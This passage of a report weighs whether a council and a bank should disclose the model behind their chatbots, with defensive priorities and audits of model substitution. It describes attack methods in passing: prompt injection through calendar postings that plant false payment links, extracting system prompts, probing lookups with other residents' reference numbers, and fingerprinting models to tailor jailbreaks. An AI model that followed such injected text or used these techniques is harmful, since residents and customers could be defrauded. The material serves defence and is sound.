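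This doesn't protect the chat box, which has to accept questions from strangers, but the council can limit what a successful attack there achieves. The assistant can't change any record, so no jailbreak can cancel a parking permit. But it can look up a permit application, and the council should assume that a visitor will get the model to try reference numbers they didn't type. Software outside the model should accept only a number that appears in the visitor's own message, and return the application's progress without a name or address. Long random reference numbers would make guessing impractical.

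The assistant's documents need similar care. A community group, or someone posing as one, could put text in the events calendar that makes the assistant give residents a false payment link. Limited permissions would not prevent this, because the assistant has to be able to answer questions. The council could have staff approve postings before the assistant can retrieve them, and have its second filter remove links to websites that aren't on an approved list. OWASP also recommends recording which retrieved passages went into each answer, which would help staff find and remove the posting behind any false link that got through.

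These limits work even if an attacker has correctly identified the version. They also work against unpublished weaknesses, whereas patching and testing help only with weaknesses that someone already knows about.

### An order of priority for Riverton

The council has a small web team and can't do everything at once. A sensible order would be:

1. **Lock any model gateway and protect the access key.** Criminals are known to look for these, and a stolen key can quickly run up a large bill. The check might take a day.
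2. **Make the inventory and patch the web server, widget and AI packages.** A flaw like React2Shell gives an attacker control of the server, and with it the key, the logs and the system prompt, whatever other defences the council has. Staff should also confirm that the widget doesn't accept a conversation history from the visitor's browser, as the flawed plugins in Kaya and colleagues' study did.
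3. **Restrict the permit lookup and screen the calendar.** This limits the harm from any jailbreak or injection, so the council doesn't have to predict which ones work on Larch. It comes after patching because an attacker who controls the server can bypass the restrictions.
4. **Log the version of each reply and limit messages.** Staff need the logs to investigate anything that goes wrong, and the limit slows down attackers who haven't practised elsewhere.
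5. **Test new snapshots and track retirement dates.** This takes the most continuing work. The items above it also reduce the damage if a new snapshot turns out to be weaker than the old one.
6. **Add alerts for identification probes.** They catch only careless attackers, and they are useful only if someone has time to read them.
7. **Remove version details from replies and error messages.** The council can do this cheaply when it next changes the server, and should send the browser only the text of the answer in any case. It shouldn't pay for a rewriting filter, which would put correct dates and fees at risk for a disguise that an attacker could probably get around.

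## Deciding what to disclose and to whom

If Riverton council hid the name "Larch" from attackers, it would also hide it from the journalist, the resident and the neighbouring council, who all have good reasons to ask. Riverton therefore has to decide how much detail to give and who should get it.

### The advice to say less

OWASP's *General controls*, part of its AI Exchange guide, includes a control called DISCRETE: "Minimize access to technical details that could help attackers." Attackers use such details to choose and tailor attacks, so OWASP expects fewer attacks to succeed if fewer details are available. It advises organisations to consider the risk before publishing technical articles about a system, and to keep technical details out of the model's output. It also suggests that organisations choosing a model consider that attackers may be less familiar with some technologies than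 with others.

That last suggestion has a cost. Researchers will also have tested an unfamiliar model less, so the council would know less about its weaknesses.

OWASP wants organisations to manage technical details as an asset, like other sensitive information. At Riverton, someone would decide before launch whether the press office may name the supplier, the model family or the exact snapshot.

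MITRE gives similar advice in the ATLAS mitigation "Limit Public Release of Information" (AML.M0000), last revised in July 2026. It covers technical information about the AI behind a product or service. It also covers researchers' names and department structures, from which an outsider might infer the techniques, models or data in use. It would probably also cover a job advert for an engineer with experience of Larch.

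Prompt Risk DB, an independent site that republishes ATLAS entries, lists seven techniques that this mitigation is meant to hinder, including searching the victim's websites and building a private imitation of its model. "Discover AI Model Family" isn't on the list, although that technique partly involves reading documentation. Limiting publication can hinder that reading, but LLMmap and similar tools need only the chatbot's answers.

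Both recommendations rest on expert judgement. MITRE's entry cites no evidence, and OWASP's cites standards and other catalogues but no measurements of whether disclosing less reduces attacks.

OWASP tells readers to weigh DISCRETE against another of its controls, AI TRANSPARENCY, which is meant to let users decide how far to rely on a system, what data to give it and what precautions to take. OWASP suggests telling users roughly how the model works, how its developer trained it and on what kind of data, how accurate it is likely to be, and what risks remain.

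None of this requires disclosing a version number. Riverton could warn residents, without mentioning Larch, that the assistant sometimes gets fees wrong and that they shouldn't type in bank details. For ordinary users, the two controls conflict less than OWASP's cross-references suggest.

MITRE doesn't mention transparency in its entry on limiting information. It does recommend an AI bill of materials, a full list of what went into building an AI system, partly so organisations can respond quickly to reported vulnerabilities. The council can follow both pieces of advice by keeping such a list and not publishing it.

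### What users do with the information

A model's name can help users judge how far to trust an answer, but only if they look it up. *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a Google-funded playbook from the University of California, Berkeley, reports a survey of 400 end users, developers and policymakers. Accuracy was the main transparency need, at 73 per cent, followed by privacy and data protection at 49 per cent. End users prioritised sources, privacy information and signs of how confident the system was.

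Only 32 per cent of the end users had ever opened a model card, a developer's description of a model's intended uses, performance and limitations. A Riverton resident would probably find a link to the council leaflet used for an answer more helpful than the version name "Larch 3, third snapshot". The version name is more useful to journalists and consumer groups who investigate on residents' behalf.

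### Checking that the supplier provides the right model

Customers have a stronger reason to want the exact version. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) sets out their problem as a statistical test. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the service gives answer y to question x, and P_spec(y | x) the same probability for the advertised model. The customer has to choose between two hypotheses:

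H₀: P(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for all the questions x that the customer sends

H₁: P(y | x) ≠ P_spec(y | x) for some of them

Under H₁, the provider might be using a smaller model from the same family, a fine-tuned variant or another developer's model, whether deliberately or by mistake. The test requires P_spec, so it can't begin until the provider names a model. If Riverton's contract specified only "an advanced AI model", almost any model would satisfy the contract.

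In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models, including in places where the developers don't sell it, without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. Fifteen of the services were run by individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves.

The researchers tested three popular services in detail. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's own service for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent, while the resellers' versions scored about 37 per cent. They then used LLMmap to check whether 24 endpoints were running the models named by their sellers. Eleven failed the identity check and three more differed substantially from the official model.

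Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint is evidence of which model is behind an endpoint, but not proof, and that it shows nothing about the seller's intentions. Poor accuracy could also come from an unstable service. The results don't cover the other 14 resellers, and a reseller could change the model behind an endpoint the day after it passed.

The audit also casts doubt on some published weaknesses. Some shadow endpoints scored lower on harmfulness than the official model, and others scored nearly twice as high. A researcher who tests jailbreaks through such a service may attribute the results to a model that never produced them. This would mislead any attacker or defender who then looks up that model's weaknesses.

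### Partial substitution

A provider can also use a different model for only some of its answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes this "dilution" from replacing the model for every answer, and lists misrepresentation, misconfiguration and cost control as possible causes.

Dilution is hard to catch with a short test. Suppose Riverton's supplier used a cheaper model for 5 per cent of questions, chosen at random. The chance that eight test questions would all reach the right model is 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent. The council would need to ask 59 questions for a 95 per cent chance that at least one reached the cheaper model. It would still have to recognise that the answer came from that model.

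*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this situation. It gives each response a score:

z = (S − μ_T) / σ_T

S measures how improbable the response is under the claimed model. μ_T and σ_T are the average and standard deviation of S for typical responses at temperature T. Honest providers use different temperatures, default system prompts and other settings, which tend to shift the scores of a whole batch together. Partial substitution can instead leave a few unusual responses in an otherwise normal batch. The researchers evaluated the method on 143,955 responses, including some from 26 honest endpoints serving two open-weight models.

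The auditor needs the claimed model's probabilities, which are straightforward to calculate with a downloaded copy. Riverton could get Larch's probabilities only if Halden supplied them.

The council could more easily compare the Larch service its assistant uses with Halden's official one. *KBF* (2026) describes a way to do this using factual questions near the limits of a model's knowledge. The method checks only whether two services give matching answers, so consistent mistakes are useful too. Across 16 commercial endpoints from eight model families, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money. It raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself.

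A method with a false-alarm rate of 17 per cent would still produce sixteen clean comparisons about one time in 20, so an alarm should lead the council to question its supplier, not to cancel the contract. To make the comparison, the council has to know which snapshot to request from Halden. Its supplier can tell it, so nobody needs to publish that information.

### Reporting flaws and checking approvals

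Kaya and colleagues could report the forged-history flaw to the right developers because they knew which plugins had it. A researcher who finds a fault in Riverton's assistant may not know whether it lies with Halden, with the widget company or with the council. The council could help by publishing the name of every supplier. It could also publish a contact address, which reveals nothing about the model, and have its staff forward reports.

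A regulator who has approved one version may want to know whether it is still running. Richardeau and colleagues designed FLIPS to match a deployed model with a library of audited ones, so that the regulator wouldn't have to repeat an expensive audit. At its corrected accuracy, FLIPS is better suited to deciding where to look than to proving a breach. If the regulator can demand the operator's records, which would also show past versions, it doesn't depend on public disclosure.

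### Kerckhoffs and Swire on secrecy

People who oppose hiding a model's version often appeal to a rule from cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Its security should depend on the key, which the users can easily change.

The rule applies well to Riverton's access key for Halden's service. Staff can replace a leaked key in minutes, whereas changing the model means testing the whole assistant again. Thousands of people know that other services run on Larch, and outsiders can estimate the version from the answers, so the council would be unwise to depend on keeping the model version secret.

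But a good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. A language model has no such key to make jailbreaks fail, and attacks succeeded against every model covered by the competitions and tests described earlier. If the council publishes Larch's version, it therefore can't rely on one small secret to keep the system safe. Kerckhoffs's principle is a reason to prepare for attackers who know the version, but it doesn't require the council to disclose it, just as Kerckhoffs didn't require armies to publish their ciphers.

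Peter Swire, an American law professor, examined when publication helps in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He asked how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, and named the four combinations:

| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

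Information sharing is the difficult case because it helps both attackers and defenders. The usual solution is to give the information to people who will use it for defence and try to keep it from everyone else. This approach suits a chatbot's full configuration, but the access key belongs under military secrecy.

Swire also argued that hiding a defence works best against a first attack, and less well once attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they find. Attackers can usually do all three with chatbots. In the calculation for Riverton, secrecy also lost its value as the number of permitted attempts grew.

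### The dispute over software component lists

Software companies have had a similar argument about the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a program's components. When someone finds a flaw in a component, an organisation with an SBOM can quickly check whether it is affected.

*Response to Software Bill of Materials Elements*, a 2021 submission to a US government consultation, objects that software component lists (SBOMs) would show attackers which components many targets share. Attackers could then search those components for undisclosed flaws and use each one against all of the targets. *SBOM Myths vs. Facts* (2021), from NTIA, the agency that ran the consultation, calls it a myth that SBOMs are "a roadmap to the attacker", but concedes that attackers can use the information.

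Alrich (2021), who writes about software security in the energy industry, argues that secrecy wouldn't help much because capable attackers will obtain a program's installation files and make their own list. He reports that an Oracle security director said the company produced its lists the same way.

Governments have since moved towards sharing. In September 2025 America's National Security Agency (NSA, 2025), the cybersecurity agency CISA and others issued guidance encouraging companies to produce and share SBOMs. DFRLab's *Why Do SBOM Haters Hate?* (2023) notes that trade associations had lobbied against federal plans to collect SBOMs, even though several companies they represent, including Google and Microsoft, had publicly supported better software security and transparency.

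Much of the dispute is about who should see a list. A government department that collects one from a supplier doesn't have to publish it. Even according to the 2021 objection, the consultation didn't specify whether lists would be public.

The comparison works well for Riverton's chat widget. Its code is sent to every visitor's browser, so an attacker can examine it whether or not the council publishes a list. The comparison works less well for the packages on the council's server, which visitors never receive.

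Alrich's argument is also weaker for the model. An outsider has to identify Larch from its answers and may get the wrong snapshot. Publishing the version removes that uncertainty, so it helps an attacker more than publishing a component list for downloadable software does.

The benefit to defenders is also smaller. A company that finds a faulty component on its list can install an update or switch the product off, but a resident who learns that Larch has a weakness can do neither. The council already has the information if its inventory is current.

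The worry about shared targets applies to both, but one council can do little about it by keeping its model secret. Attackers already know which models are popular, so they don't need Riverton's about page to decide that Larch is worth studying.

### How much detail to give

The choice isn't simply between naming the model and hiding it. Riverton could stop at any of five levels:

| Level | Use to residents, customers and regulators | Use to attackers |
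|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | They know to check important answers | Almost none, since the chat box usually makes it obvious |
| Supplier | They know which company may handle their questions | A shorter list of candidate models |
| Family | They can find published tests and known limitations | A starting point for choosing attacks and a narrower field for a classifier |
| Exact version | They can try to reproduce an error and check for substitution | The right copy to practise on |
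| Full configuration | An auditor can examine how the whole assistant behaves | A close copy of the assistant to practise on |

Residents gain most from the first two levels. The exact version matters mainly to people who run tests, including journalists, auditors and attackers.

Knowing the exact version probably gives an attacker a moderate advantage. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, more than half of the reliable jailbreaks also worked reliably on unrelated models. However, an attacker with time for only one method gained more from knowing a model's lineage.

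Disclosing the full configuration could be a bigger step than disclosing the version. Park and colleagues found that the system prompt alone can greatly change an attack's success rate. An attacker can't predict that change from the version, but can measure it privately if they also have the prompt, the filter settings and the retrieval method.

Smith and Luka nevertheless list high-level system prompts among the things an organisation might disclose. Riverton could tell residents, in a published summary, that the assistant handles only council business, gives no legal advice and answers from the council's pages. Residents would then know what to expect, and the exact wording and filter thresholds could stay private. The council should still write the prompt assuming that someone will extract it.

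Where a law or licence already sets a minimum level, an operator can choose only whether to go beyond it.

### Who should receive it

Smith and Luka compare transparency to a building's documentation. Occupants need signs and exits, operators need blueprints, and inspectors need compliance reports. By the same reasoning, Riverton has four audiences with different needs.

**The public.** Attackers as well as residents can read an about page, so the council should assume that anything on it is permanently public. It also has to keep the page current, because naming last year's snapshot would mislead the journalist, even though it would also waste an attacker's time. Riverton could date each statement and link page updates to its inventory.

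**Researchers.** In a vulnerability disclosure policy, an organisation tells outsiders how to report a flaw, which systems they may test and which methods are prohibited. It usually also promises not to take legal action against people who follow the policy. Anyone can claim to be a researcher, so publishing the policy doesn't give the council a trusted group to share secrets with.

The council doesn't have to share the version in advance. A researcher can quote a reply's reference number, and staff can look up the snapshot in their log. Staff can then give the researcher the version if it is needed to confirm a fix, or send the details to Halden themselves.

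**Customers and auditors under contract.** A contract can restrict how recipients use the information, so an organisation can disclose more detail to them. Riverton is also a customer of its supplier, so it should ask for the exact snapshot, advance notice of changes, the names of any models used for routing, and the right to run comparisons. A claim about the version is more useful if the contract provides a remedy when the claim turns out to be false.

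A contract can't stop a recipient from leaking information, so the council could show an auditor the filter settings on the council's own computers instead of sending a copy. It could also withhold access keys, since auditing the assistant's behaviour doesn't require them.

**Internal staff.** The web team needs the full configuration to repair the assistant, but not everyone at the council does. Staff who answer residents' calls need to know what the assistant can't do and where to send complaints. The press office needs a list of approved facts. Otherwise an employee might refuse to name a supplier the council has already made public, or paste a screenshot of the filter settings into a launch post.

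### Riverton and a bank

A second fictional organisation, Calder Bank, has an assistant that also runs on Larch. Customers log in to use it, and it can read their accounts and move money. The two organisations have reason to disclose different things, even though their assistants use the same model and have the same known weaknesses.

The cost of publishing a version can be written as:

extra loss = N × q × (p₁ − p₀) × L

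N is the number of attackers in a year, and q is the share who wouldn't otherwise identify the version. An attacker succeeds with probability p₁ if the version is known and p₀ if it isn't, and each success costs L. The earlier calculation gave 87.5 and 28 per cent for an attacker with three attempts. Suppose that q is 30 per cent for both organisations, and that the other figures are these:

| | Attackers a year | Loss per success | Extra loss from publishing |
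|---|---|---|---|
| Riverton | 20 | £200 | About £700 |
| Calder Bank, if the model can move money alone | 500 | £5,000 | About £446,000 |
| Calder Bank, if a separate approval stops 99% of false payments | 500 | £5,000, when a payment gets through | About £4,500 |

These figures are all invented, but they show how much the loss depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. Without the approval, Calder would lose about £2.2 million a year if the version were public, and keeping it secret would save about a fifth of that. The approval would prevent 99 per cent of the loss whether or not the version was public, so the bank should introduce it before deciding what to disclose on the about page.

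OWASP recommends that, without this kind of check, an assistant's session combine no more than two of the following: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change something or communicate externally. If a session needs all three, a person should supervise it. Riverton's assistant reads visitors' messages and calendar postings and can look up permit applications, but it can't change a record. Calder's assistant reads text that strangers attach to payments, sees private accounts and transfers money, so it meets all three conditions.

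OWASP describes several ways to supervise the assistant. The assistant could prepare a payment without being able to release it. The customer would see the amount and payee on the bank's own screen and approve that exact payment. If the assistant changed either detail, the approval would become invalid. The bank could add a delay or a second approver for the largest payments. A limit on the session's total would stop an attacker from splitting one large theft into many small transfers.

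People who are asked for too many approvals can start to accept them without reading. MITRE therefore advises matching the amount of human approval to the consequences of each action. Calder might ask for a simple confirmation when a customer moves money between their own accounts, and a fuller check when the payee is new.

Even with good payment approvals, Calder has more reason than Riverton to keep the version off its public pages. Some customers will approve a false payment, and stolen money may be impossible to recover. Calder can also limit attempts per account, which is harder to evade than Riverton's limit per browser or internet address, so an attacker's first few tries matter more. MITRE warns that such limits may not stop attacks developed on an offline copy. Publishing the version makes those attacks easier to prepare.

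Public disclosure also matters less at the bank because its regulator and auditors can check the assistant on customers' behalf. Calder could give them the exact version, the dates of every change and the full test results. Riverton may have nobody with the time or authority to inspect its assistant, so journalists and residents have to do more of the checking, using only the information they can obtain.

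The two organisations might therefore decide as follows:

| Audience | Riverton | Calder Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Use of AI, supplier, family, exact version with dates, limitations | Use of AI, what the assistant can do, limitations, how to dispute a payment |
| Researchers | A reporting address, and the version on request | A reporting address, and the version if a confirmed report requires it |
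| Customers and auditors under contract | Version history and configuration | Version history, configuration, payment controls and test results |
| Internal staff | Full configuration for the web team, approved facts for others | The same, with separate access to payment controls |

Publishing the exact version adds little risk for Riverton, because the assistant can't change anything and Halden's release list already shows which version "Larch 3" probably refers to. The council should restrict the permit lookup and screen the calendar before publishing. If it can't keep the published version current, it should publish only the model family and use its log to answer enquiries.

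Calder shouldn't invent a false model name, but it has to accept that the real one may come out, because Halden might announce the bank as a customer or an outsider might identify Larch from its answers. The bank could ask Halden not to publicise the contract. It could also publish the names of older versions some months after replacing them, once its own tests show that known attacks on the old version no longer work on the new one. A customer disputing a payment from the spring could then find out which version had prepared it.
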